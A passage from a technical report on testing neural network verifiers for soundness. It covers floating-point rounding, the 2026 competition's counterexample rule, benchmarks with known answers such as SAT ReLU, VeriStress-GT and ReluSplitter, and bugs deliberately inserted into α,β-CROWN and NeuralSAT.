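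ACT was much weaker on some other benchmarks. It verified 139 instances on a set of language-processing networks, where α,β-CROWN verified 418, and 1 on a set of networks that encode logic problems, where α,β-CROWN verified 50. Marabou's results had the same pattern in 2023. The pattern does not show that any of ACT's answers is false, because its method may just be better suited to transformers. But α,β-CROWN left 77 of the instances unresolved, and the consistency check cannot confirm ACT's answers on them, because it finds errors in bounds only where a sample reveals them. It is also unclear from the entry in the competition report whether the check was running.

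ACT did not enter that year's SoundnessBench category, so the competition did not test it on hidden counterexamples. Running it on the 20 transformer instances with hidden counterexamples in the original SoundnessBench would take at most 34 minutes at the original time limit.

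## Deciding cases that turn on rounding

A developer who traces a false verification may find no bug. Every bound and the answer "verified" may be correct in exact arithmetic, yet the network misclassifies the planted point when the developer runs it. This can happen because most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers, while computers run networks with numbers of limited precision. Before attributing the error to the verifier, a tester has to know whether the network misclassifies the point in exact arithmetic or only in limited precision.

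### One sum with two results

Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Between 67 million and 134 million, the format can represent only multiples of 8, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the operations:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

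In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1. Suppose these are the last operations in a network and the result is the margin. A margin of zero counts as a counterexample, so a program finds one if it uses the first order but not if it uses the second. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic correctly returns "verified".

Trained networks seldom combine numbers of such different sizes, but they add up thousands of products, and different libraries and processors add them in different orders. Rounding can change the result of each 32-bit operation by up to about 6 parts in 100 million, and later layers can enlarge the error.

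### Where the counterexample holds

A tester should check a planted counterexample in three settings:

- **Exact arithmetic.** If the margin is zero or below without any rounding, a verifier that returns "verified" is wrong by its own standard.
- **The reference program.** This is the software that everyone has agreed to use for checking answers, such as ONNX Runtime in the competition. It makes disputes easy to settle, but it rounds like any other program.
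- **The deployed program.** This is the software and hardware on which the network will run in practice. A user's safety depends on this one.

For a ReLU network, the tester can compute the margin exactly by using fractions. The weights and the planted input are floating-point numbers, which are all fractions, and the network only adds, multiplies and compares them. Tanh, sigmoid and softmax produce values that fractions can't express, but high-precision interval arithmetic can bound the margin tightly enough to show its sign, unless the margin is extremely close to zero.

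For years, the competition's file format left unclear which kind of arithmetic an instance was about, because version 1.0 gave users no way to state the number type (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). Version 2.0 requires a type such as float32 for every input and output. The paper also defines an interpretation of the language in which all numbers are real numbers.

This leaves some ambiguity. A VNN-LIB query refers to a separate network file in the ONNX format, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it has not announced a release date. ONNX also doesn't always fix the order of arithmetic operations, so declaring float32 would not settle which of the two sums above is correct.

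### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured how close to the decision boundary an input must be before rounding matters. It tested a certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change. If the input moves by at most ε, the margin changes by at most Lε. So if the margin at the original example is above Lε, there is no counterexample within ε, provided the network computes exactly. The certifier itself calculates in exact fractions, so any false result must come from rounding in the network.

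Murray used three image classifiers. From a test image, his search crossed the decision boundary with an attack and then repeatedly halved the distance back towards the image. This produced pairs of inputs extremely close together, where the certifier had approved one but the network classified the other differently. He stopped after finding 30 pairs for each network. The radii at which they occurred depended on the number format:

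| Format | Radii of the counterexamples found |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the standard radii for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a PGD search over ordinary 8-bit images found no counterexamples in 32-bit arithmetic for any of the certified test images. PGD can miss counterexamples, so this doesn't prove that none exist. But most test images passed the check by margins far larger than the rounding errors.

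The planted points in SoundnessBench are also fairly far from the boundary by this measure. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distances were more than 100 times the largest 32-bit radius in the table. Murray measured straight-line distance, while Zhou and colleagues measured the largest change in any coordinate. The straight-line distance is never smaller, so the comparison still holds. It is rough, though, because the networks are different and some planted points may be much closer to the boundary than the average.

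### Leaving a gap at the planted point

The simplest way to avoid a dispute is to plant a counterexample at which the wrong class wins by much more than the rounding error. Zhou and colleagues trained for a lead of 0.01, which is 100 times the competition's output tolerance of 0.0001. It is also more than 80,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1, which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

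The same lead would be too small for some shorter formats. In standard 16-bit floating point it spans about ten neighbouring numbers, and in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, only about one. A tester who wants instances for such networks needs a larger lead, which makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. Hidden counterexamples are therefore probably harder to make for low-precision networks.

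A network can miss its training target, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the leads their networks achieved. Their check required only that the wrong class win at the planted point, so a lead of 0.00001 would pass. The leads can't be calculated from the distances to the boundary alone, because they also depend on how steeply the scores change.

This matters little for the average-pooling errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, because the developers found the bug in the code. It matters more for Marabou's 29 false verifications, whose cause is still unconfirmed. Rounding seems unlikely to explain so many, but the leads at those points would show whether it could.

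A tester can record each planted point's margin and rounding error with little extra work. After training, the tester computes the margin in exact or very high precision, then runs the network in 32-bit arithmetic on several processors and with several libraries. The differences between the results give a rough estimate of the rounding error. The tester keeps only the points whose margin is many times larger than this estimate.

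Every coordinate of the planted point is at most 2% of the radius from the edge of the box, so storing it as a 32-bit number can occasionally push it outside. Writing the box's bounds to the instance file as decimals may also round them. The final check should therefore compare the stored point with the bounds in the file.

### The 2026 competition's rule

Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because relaxing the input limits enlarges the region, so a property that is true in the original region can be false in the larger one. One tool could then prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to the relaxed one, and the rules could count both answers as correct.

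Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is 1.00005 − x. The lowest margin is 0.00005, at x = 1, so "verified" is the right answer. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, because the margin there is −0.00005.

In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They run each submitted input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, with ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, on a CPU, and ignore any output values that the tool supplied. The result then falls into one of three classes:

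| Submitted input | Output of the reference run | Points | Can it refute another tool's "verified"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification exactly | Meets the counterexample conditions exactly | Full | Yes |
| Meets the specification exactly | Meets them only within 0.0001 | Full | No |
| Any other case | | Penalty | No |

The middle class protects tools that find a genuine counterexample very close to the boundary. A tool may calculate a margin just below zero where ONNX Runtime calculates one just above, and the organisers did not want to penalise the tool for that difference. They also did not want such a doubtful case to count against a tool that had proved the property.

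In the made-up instance, the organisers would now reject x = 1.0001 because it is outside the region. A tool could still submit x = 1, whose margin of 0.00005 is positive but within the tolerance. That tool would get full points, and so would one that answered "verified". Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but the tolerated counterexample no longer establishes that the property is false.

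Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also leaves a harder problem open. ONNX Runtime rounds too, so its result near a boundary may differ from exact arithmetic. Suppose the true margin at some input is 10⁻⁸ but ONNX Runtime computes −10⁻⁸. The input would count as a full counterexample, and the organisers would penalise a verifier that had correctly proved the property for real numbers. In the opposite case, a real counterexample could end up in the middle class and fail to expose a false proof.

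Fixing the software versions makes these decisions repeatable, but they still depend on the software and may also depend on the processor. The organisers run the check on whichever of three machine types each team chose for its tool, so an input extremely close to the boundary might count as a full counterexample on one type and not on another.

Verifiers can also return false "falsified" answers on instances at the very edge of robustness, as Troxell and colleagues observed at 0.999 of the exact radius. A planted point with a lead of 0.01 avoids most of these problems, because the reference run would have to be wrong by 0.01 before the point stopped counting as a full counterexample.

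### Testing tools that verify the program

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to verify the program that will run instead of a mathematical description of the network. A C program specifies the number types and the order of most operations. General-purpose software verifiers can analyze such programs, including their rounding. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, released in October 2025, tests how well these verifiers work on neural networks.

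Of the benchmark's 912 C programs, 450 satisfy their property and 462 violate it. The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For functions of one 32-bit number, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* determines whether the property holds by trying all of the about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

Some of these answers differ from the ones in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. At x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.0000029 it is about 0.9374999. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number just above 16, where the spacing between 32-bit numbers doubles. The computer rounds this number up, which makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small. For the property that SoftSign never decreases,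 a verifier for real numbers should therefore return "verified", and a verifier for the C program should return "falsified".

The 2026 revision of the paper covers eight software verifiers:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | False alarm | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
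| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

The tools answered correctly in only 11% of runs and wrongly in about 3%. They did best on single layers with at most ten inputs, where they answered correctly in 42% of runs. CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the 296 programs with networks for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. These tools therefore cannot yet replace neural network verifiers, even though they address the more relevant question.

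Many of the false alarms occurred because the verifiers lacked information about the arithmetic. C programs call a standard library for functions such as the exponential, and the language does not specify exactly how the library rounds. When the researchers added the source code of one such library, MUSL, to the 180 programs that needed it, CBMC and Pinaka stopped giving nearly all of their wrong answers on those programs and lost almost no correct ones. The same change made CPAChecker and PeSCo answer more often, but most of their answers on those programs were wrong.

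The benchmark's answers also depend on assumptions about arithmetic. Its answers for mathematical functions assume that the library rounds every result correctly, which real libraries do not always do. For two groups of networks from the neural network competition, the researchers translated the files into C and reran the known counterexamples. They removed 2 of 208 instances because none of the counterexamples still worked. They had no such check for the 125 instances in these groups listed as safe, so they had to trust the competition's verifiers, which reason about real numbers.

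Known answers have nevertheless exposed serious bugs. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC, which the same researchers help develop, returned many more "safe" answers than earlier versions. A large share were wrong because of a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. Nobody noticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. Wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version, rose to ten in 2025 and returned to zero in 2026.

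### Proofs for deployed networks

*No Soundness in the Real World*, a 2025 study, found that all the verifiers it tested were unsound for deployed networks. Even verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations are designed to produce bounds that contain the network's exact output. Users need bounds that contain the deployed program's output, which can differ from the exact one.

The sum from the beginning of this section shows why the usual precautions don't help. Interval arithmetic protects a calculation by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If the verifier computes (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, no rounding occurs, and it correctly concludes that the result is exactly 1. If the deployed program adds the numbers in the other order, it gets 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds. Exact arithmetic would not help either, because it also gives 1.

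On parallel hardware, the order of the additions can change between runs. The same input can then produce several outputs, and a sound verifier would have to cover all of them. The study argues that this is computationally much harder than bounding the exact output, and its authors know of no existing method that does it.

Murray's results suggest that the difference seldom matters for ordinarily trained 32-bit networks at the usual radii. The 2025 study used networks designed to exploit the difference, so its results do not show how often ordinary networks are affected. The study's results matter most to a user who receives a network from someone they don't trust.

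A verifier can also allow for the rounding in the network explicitly, as Murray does in his own certifier. In simplified form, let D be the most by which the computed margin can differ from the exact one anywhere in the region. Moving from the original example to another input can lower the exact margin by at most Lε. Rounding can make the computed margin too high by D at the first input and too low by D at the second. The check therefore becomes

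computed margin at x₀ > Lε + 2D

The separate term is needed because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so no value of L can account for it. The stricter check certifies fewer inputs. The loss was small on all of Murray's networks except the one for CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of it.

The guarantee covers programs that round each operation to the nearest representable number and use activation functions, such as ReLU, that add no rounding. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program without a proof of correctness, so its "verified" answers need testing like those of any other tool.

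## Building known-answer instances without training

Training a network around planted points takes a lot of computation and leaves the right answers to the regular instances unknown. Other methods derive the answer from the network's structure, and some of them can produce true properties as well as false ones.

Only an instance with a false property can expose a tool that wrongly returns "verified". Instances with true properties can expose a wrong "falsified", and they also measure how many true properties a tool can prove before it runs out of time.

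### Logic formulas as networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark, which turns logic formulas into networks. Each formula is made of clauses, and a clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes every clause true. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 competition set has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable.

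*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the construction in full. A formula with two variables and four clauses is enough to show it:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

This formula is unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause. The network takes inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has one hidden neuron per clause, which equals 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 if the clause holds:

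n₁ = max(1 − x₁ − x₂, 0)

n₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

n₃ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

n₄ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

The first output, y₁ = 1 − n₁ − n₂ − n₃ − n₄, reaches 1 only if all four neurons are zero. When every input is 0 or 1, y₁ ≥ 1 means that the formula is true. This fails when inputs can be fractions. At (0.5, 0.5) all four neurons are zero and y₁ is 1, although the formula has no solution.

A second output excludes the fractions. It uses two more hidden neurons per variable, max(x, 0) and max(2x − 1, 0). The first of these is just x for the allowed inputs, so

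y₂ = x₁ − max(2x₁ − 1, 0) + x₂ − max(2x₂ − 1, 0)

Each variable's contribution to y₂ is 0 at x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The sum is therefore 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1; at (0.5, 0.5), for example, it is 1.

A counterexample must satisfy both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. No input does, so "verified" is the right answer. With c clauses and v variables, the network has c + 2v hidden neurons, so this one has 4 + 4 = 8. If the tester deletes the fourth clause, n₄ disappears, and the input (1, 1) gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so the right answer becomes "falsified".

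The tester also needs large formulas that are known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To make a satisfiable formula, the generator picks an assignment and adds random clauses that the assignment satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, it starts from the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replaces a clause with two copies of it, adding a new variable to one and that variable's negation to the other. Replacing "x₁" with "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂)", and "not x₁" in the same way, gives the formula above. Each replacement leaves the formula's meaning unchanged, so anyone who knows the steps can reverse them to recover the contradiction.

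Labels of this kind depend on the construction being right. The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, used a different condition to force a variable close to 0 or 1:

max(δ − x, 0) + max(x − 1 + δ, 0) ≤ δ, for some small δ

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that every x between 0 and 1 satisfies this. At x = 0.5, both terms are zero. In the four-clause example, the old condition would accept (0.5, 0.5) as a counterexample. The property would then be false but labeled true, and the tester would mark any verifier that answered correctly as wrong.

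Rounding causes little trouble. At a true-or-false assignment, every value in the network is a small whole number, which 32-bit arithmetic stores exactly. A tool that returns 0.000001 instead of 0 gets a y₂ slightly above zero, but the 2026 rule that Ladner and colleagues describe allows this, and the tester already has the exact assignment. The tolerance of 0.0001 also cannot turn an unsatisfiable instance into a satisfiable one. An input with y₂ ≤ 0.0001 is so close to a true-or-false assignment that the neuron for a broken clause is still at least 0.9999, which leaves y₁ at 0.0001 or less.

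The benchmark is weaker as a test for false "verified" answers. In preliminary runs, Manino, who posted the code as emanino in *NeuroCodeBench*, found that Marabou solved all the satisfiable instances instantly, so those instances did not test its proofs. On the unsatisfiable instances, Marabou began to time out once there were more than two variables. The unsatisfiable instances are therefore a demanding test of a verifier's ability to prove properties, but only for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The generator takes a random seed, so an organiser can make a new secret set without training anything.

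### Setting the radius just above or below the limit

A tester can also take an existing network and calculate r*, the smallest distance an input must move before the prediction changes. An instance with ε slightly below r* is robust, and one with ε slightly above r* has a counterexample. Troxell and colleagues find r* by mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation in which the conditions are linear and some variables must be whole numbers.

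The whole-number variables represent the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU has input s and output r, and s is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A variable a, which can be only 0 or 1, and four linear conditions describe the ReLU exactly:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ s,  r ≤ u·a,  r ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth conditions force r to equal s. If a is 0, the first and third force r to be 0. The description stays exact even if the range from l to u is loose. For each wrong class k, the solver looks for the smallest t such that some input within t of x₀ in every coordinate gives class k at least as high a score as the correct class. The smallest t over all wrong classes is r*.

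In the toy network from the beginning of the report, the two ReLUs together compute |x₁ + x₂|. Let the margin be 3 − |x₁ + x₂| and let x₀ be (0, 0). Within radius t of x₀, the sum can reach 2t, so the margin first reaches zero at t = 1.5. If ε is 0.999 times this value (1.4985), the lowest margin is 0.003 and the instance is robust. If ε is 1.001 times this value (1.5015), the lowest margin is −0.003 and there is a counterexample.

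Unlike the other constructions, this method works on ordinary trained networks without changing their weights. But finding r* is at least as hard as verifying the network, so the method is practical only for small networks. Troxell and colleagues used networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 neurons each.

The label also depends on the solver, especially below r*. The tester can check a label above r* by running the network on the input the solver returns, but has to trust the solver's result that no closer counterexample exists for a label below r*. That result is the same kind of claim as a verifier's "verified" output, and the solver has its own bugs and tolerances. If a verifier under test calls the same solver, a shared fault could produce a wrong label and a wrong answer that agree.

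Solver settings matter when ε is very close to r*. Gurobi, for example, stops by default once its best solution is within 0.01% of the bound it has proved. The true radius may then be up to 0.01% smaller than the reported one, so an instance at 0.9999 of the reported radius might not be robust. Some of the study's instances were this close. A tester can avoid the problem by setting ε to the proved lower bound, instead of the best solution, times a factor below 1. When ε is above the radius, the input the solver found has a margin of almost exactly zero, so rounding may determine whether it counts as a counterexample. The tester should therefore search the slightly larger box for an input with a clearly negative margin.

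### Networks that are robust by design

Troxell and colleagues call their collection VeriStress-GT, for verifier stress-testing via ground truth. Besides the exact-radius method, it contains eight ways to build a network for a given box so that the property holds. Three of them show how a verification problem can be hard even when the property has a short proof.

**A constant on the box.** The first layers of the network turn every allowed input into the same point. For a single input with centre 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the allowed range is 0.2 to 0.4, and the layers compute

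p = 1 + max(0.2 − x, 0) + max(x − 0.4, 0)

Both ReLUs are zero throughout the range, so p is always 1. The network that follows, however large, therefore gives the same scores everywhere in the box. The tester runs it at one point in the box, and if the correct class scores highest there, it scores highest throughout. Simple range calculation also shows that p is exactly 1, so this construction tests whether a tool can handle a large network but requires little reasoning. In the study, the four tools that could read these networks verified all five instances, in about four to six seconds on average.

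**Paired biases.** Two neurons receive the same quantity s but add different constants to it. Let s lie between −1 and 1, and let the correct class's score be

f = 0.1 + max(s + 0.5, 0) − max(s − 0.5, 0)

while every wrong class scores 0. Since s + 0.5 is always larger than s − 0.5, the first ReLU is never smaller than the second. The score is therefore at least 0.1, and the property is true for every input.

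A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately misses this. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 0.5, so the range calculation gives f ≥ 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Straight-line bounds are tighter because they keep s in the formula. Over this range, the first ReLU is at least (s + 0.5)/4 and the second is at most (s + 1)/4. Subtracting cancels s and gives f ≥ 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025, which still isn't positive.

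A single split at s = −0.5 is enough to prove that f is at least 0.1. When s is below −0.5, both ReLUs are zero and f is 0.1. When s is above −0.5, the first ReLU equals s + 0.5 and the second is at most a third of that, so f is again at least 0.1.

The problem becomes difficult when the difference is repeated many times. In VeriStress-GT, s is the output of a convolution, and the score averages the difference over many pairs of channels and all positions in the image. The largest settings in the study, 32 pairs and 16 × 16 positions, would together give 8,192 differences. If all of them had the numbers above, a verifier would have to settle more than a fifth of them before the average bound became positive, and each split can double the number of subproblems. Each of the five tools verified between 31 and 36 of the 46 instances.

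**Input corners.** A function whose graph only bends upwards, called convex, takes its highest value in a box at one of the corners. A sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex. For two inputs between −1 and 1, take

h = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

At the four corners h is 2, 2, 0 and 0, so it never exceeds 2 in the box. The tester gives the correct class a constant score of 0 and the wrong class a score of h − 2.1, so the margin is 2.1 − h, which is at least 0.1. The range calculation assumes both ReLUs can reach 2 at once, so its lower bound on the margin is −1.9. Straight-line bounds raise this only to −0.9.

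Checking every corner limits how many inputs h can depend on, although the network may have other inputs that h ignores. The guaranteed margin must also be larger than the accumulated rounding error, or it may not hold when the program runs. The study used slopes as steep as a million with ε = 0.2, so the value entering a ReLU can reach 200,000, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/64 apart.

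### Five verifiers on 225 instances

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such instances, with a limit of 600 seconds each, on a 32-core server. The paper lists no graphics processor, which some of these tools normally use. Every property was labeled true.

| Verifier | Verified | Falsified (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
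| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The eight wrong answers come from 1,125 runs. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them mainly to numerical tolerances, as in the false answers at 0.999 of the exact radius. This is plausible, since a solver that accepts tiny violations of its conditions will accept an input just outside the box or just short of the boundary. The explanation can be tested by checking the returned inputs in exact arithmetic. If an input lies in the box and the network misclassifies it, the label is wrong.

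That possibility is real for some of the labels. Troxell and colleagues say that all the instances come with analytic proofs, but 31 rely on the optimisation solver and another 22 on a numerical search. Those 22 are polynomial networks, in which each neuron raises its input to a power. For these, they place the box close to a known point on the decision boundary and then have to show that no other part of the boundary enters it. In these experiments they checked this by running an optimiser from 50 random starting points and keeping the instance if it found no crossing. Such a failed search is the same sort of evidence as a failed attack. The other 172 instances have proofs that a reader can check on paper.

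The totals partly reflect which networks each tool could read, so the results for each construction show the tools' strength more clearly. On the exact-radius instances, NeuralSAT verified 27 of 31, nnenum 24 and the other three tools 19 each. The tools differed most on 14 instances in which the inputs to each pair of neurons add up to a positive constant, so at least one neuron in the pair is always active. PyRAT verified all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2, while nnenum could not process them.

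Because a timeout on a true property is always a missed proof, a tester can ask what made the proof hard. Troxell and colleagues propose five measurements. One is a relative gap, which is the lowest margin found by sampling minus the lower bound from range calculation, divided by that lowest margin. In the corner example, if sampling finds the true minimum of 0.1, the relative gap is (0.1 + 1.9)/0.1 = 20. They also measured it on 90 handwritten-digit instances from a competition, and the last 16 had relative gaps of at least 200,000. Very loose bounds are therefore a likely reason for timeouts on those 16, and a developer could try tighter bounds there before changing how the tool splits.

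### The "or" bug

The most serious error Troxell and colleagues found was a false "verified" result on instances with ε above the exact radius. They do not name the verifier, which is open-source.

When there are several wrong classes, a counterexample is an input at which any of them scores higher than the correct class. In an early stage that used mixed-integer programming, the verifier checked each wrong class in turn but returned only the last result. If class 1 can outscore the correct class somewhere in the box but class 2, checked last, cannot, the verifier finds a counterexample for class 1 and still reports "verified".

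The correct rule is to return "falsified" as soon as any alternative is found possible, and "verified" only after ruling out every alternative. If none has been found possible but at least one remains unresolved, the result is "unknown". Troxell and colleagues proposed this correction, and the developers adopted it.

The bug appears only if the last alternative class cannot win and an earlier one can. A radius just above r* tends to produce this combination, because usually only the nearest wrong class can win there. With five classes there are four alternatives, so if their order is unrelated to distance, the nearest class comes before the last in three cases out of four. At a much larger radius, the last class can often win too, and the faulty code then returns the right answer by luck.

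SoundnessBench could not have revealed this bug because its networks have two classes, which leaves only one alternative class to check. Planting the counterexamples in networks with several classes would remove this limitation. The networks in the exact-radius instances have no pooling layers, so those instances could not have revealed the average-pooling bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

### Rewriting an instance without changing its answer

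*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a program that makes an existing instance harder. The new network computes the same function as the original, so the answer stays the same, even if nobody knows what it is.

The program looks for ReLUs that stay active throughout the input region. Such a neuron passes its input through unchanged, so a verifier can treat it as exactly linear. In an example from the paper, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and a neuron computes max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0). The sum inside lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always active. ReluSplitter chooses a number in this range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

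p = max(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, 0)

q = max(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5, 0)

m = max(p − q + 4.5, 0)

At (1, 1), p is 0 and q is 1.5, so m is 3, the same as the old neuron's value. At (4, 2), p is 2.5 and q is 0, so m is 7, as before. The outputs always agree because max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) equals u for every number u. But p and q can each be zero or positive within the region, so a verifier now has to approximate both or split on them. The small example network goes from two such neurons to four, and from 4 possible combinations of states to 16.

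ReluSplitter uses auto_LiRPA to compute the ranges, but an error in a range would not make the known answer wrong. The identity holds for any number in place of 4.5, so a wrong range would only make the new instance easier than intended.

Li and Nguyen tested the method on four sets of instances from the competition, keeping only those that the verifiers could solve quickly. On 41 handwritten-digit instances, the four verifiers took on average about 6 to 13 times as long after rewriting. The slowdown varied widely between instances. For example, α,β-CROWN took almost 150 times as long on one instance but only 10% longer on the median one. Networks enlarged to the same size without the extra unstable neurons caused much smaller slowdowns on these instances, so size alone does not explain the effect. On two sets of image classifiers, Li and Nguyen reran 55 rewritten instances that had timed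 out, with a 20-minute limit, and the verifiers solved only seven.

Both versions must get the same answer, which makes them useful for testing soundness. If a verifier finds a valid counterexample for one version and reports the other as verified, the "verified" result is wrong, unless the case is so close that rounding decides the answer. Li and Nguyen saw no such contradiction, although nnenum crashed on some rewritten instances that it had handled in their original form. The comparison can't expose an error if the tool makes the same mistake on both versions or times out on one of them.

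A planted counterexample would remove the first blind spot, because "verified" would be wrong on both versions. Rewriting the ReLU networks in SoundnessBench would produce new, harder instances without retraining. The function and its gradients stay the same apart from rounding, so attacks that missed the planted point should still miss it. The tester would only have to run each new network once at the planted point to confirm that it is still a counterexample. Nobody seems to have published such a set. ReluSplitter also can't rewrite tanh, sigmoid or attention layers.

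### Whether violated instances are easy

Troxell and colleagues focus on robust instances partly because non-robust ones are easier to classify, since attacks such as PGD often expose them quickly. This is true of SAT ReLU, at least for Marabou, but not of SoundnessBench, because Zhou and colleagues trained its networks against PGD and kept only the planted counterexamples that attacks missed.

A violated instance from an ordinary network has been through neither step, so an attack will often succeed. The claim holds for the instances people usually collect, but not for violated instances in general. The logic encoding also gives a theoretical reason. A method that quickly found a counterexample in every violated instance would also quickly solve every satisfiable formula, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

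### Choosing between the methods

A tool could also recognise some of these instances and treat them specially, which matters mainly in competitions. SAT ReLU's hidden layer has only the weights −1, 0, 1 and 2. Many of the networks in VeriStress-GT give every wrong class a constant score of zero, and ReluSplitter leaves pairs of neurons whose weights are negative multiples of each other. The exact-radius method leaves no such pattern, because the network is ordinary and only the radius is unusual.

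| Method | Error it can expose | Strength of the known answer | Networks covered | Resemblance to trained networks | Ease of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden counterexample | False "verified" | High: run the network at the planted point | Nine designs so far, including attention | Trained, but on random data | Low, though the points lie near corners |
| SAT ReLU, satisfiable | False "verified" | High: run the network at the known assignment | One hidden ReLU layer | None | High |
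| SAT ReLU, unsatisfiable | False "falsified", missed proofs | High: undo the clause replacements | One hidden ReLU layer | None | High |
| Exact radius, ε above r* | False "verified" | High if an input has a clearly negative margin | Small ReLU networks | Can be an ordinary trained network | Low |
| Exact radius, ε below r* | False "falsified", missed proofs | Depends on the solver and its tolerances | Small ReLU networks | Can be an ordinary trained network | Low |
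| Robust by design | False "falsified", missed proofs | High with a proof on paper, lower for the polynomial networks | ReLU, convolution, attention, polynomial | Low | Often high |
| ReluSplitter | Contradiction between two versions | As strong as the original answer | Fully connected and convolutional ReLU layers | Keeps the original function | High |

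## What a clean result shows and what checked proofs add

A verifier passes SoundnessBench if it never returns "verified" on the 206 instances with a hidden counterexample. How much confidence a pass justifies depends on how large a bug must be before the benchmark exposes it. Zhou and colleagues measured this by deliberately adding bugs to two verifiers.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

They modified α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran both with input splitting on the four networks that use their simplest convolutional design. These networks contain 36 hidden counterexamples.

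One bug made every range too narrow. It reduced the radius from ε to (1 − α)ε and moved both ends of each hidden neuron's range a fraction α of the way towards the neuron's value at the original example. If that value is 1 and the correct range runs from −3 to 5, α = 0.25 gives a range from −2 to 4. The other bug made branch and bound discard a random fraction β of the new subproblems after each split, without examining them.

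Zhou and colleagues then searched for the smallest α and β at which a tool falsely verified one instance in a network, and the smallest at which it falsely verified every instance. Each cell lists the value for α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second.

| ε | Inputs | α, first false answer | α, all false | β, first false answer | β, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.42 |
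| 0.2 | 75 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.44 |

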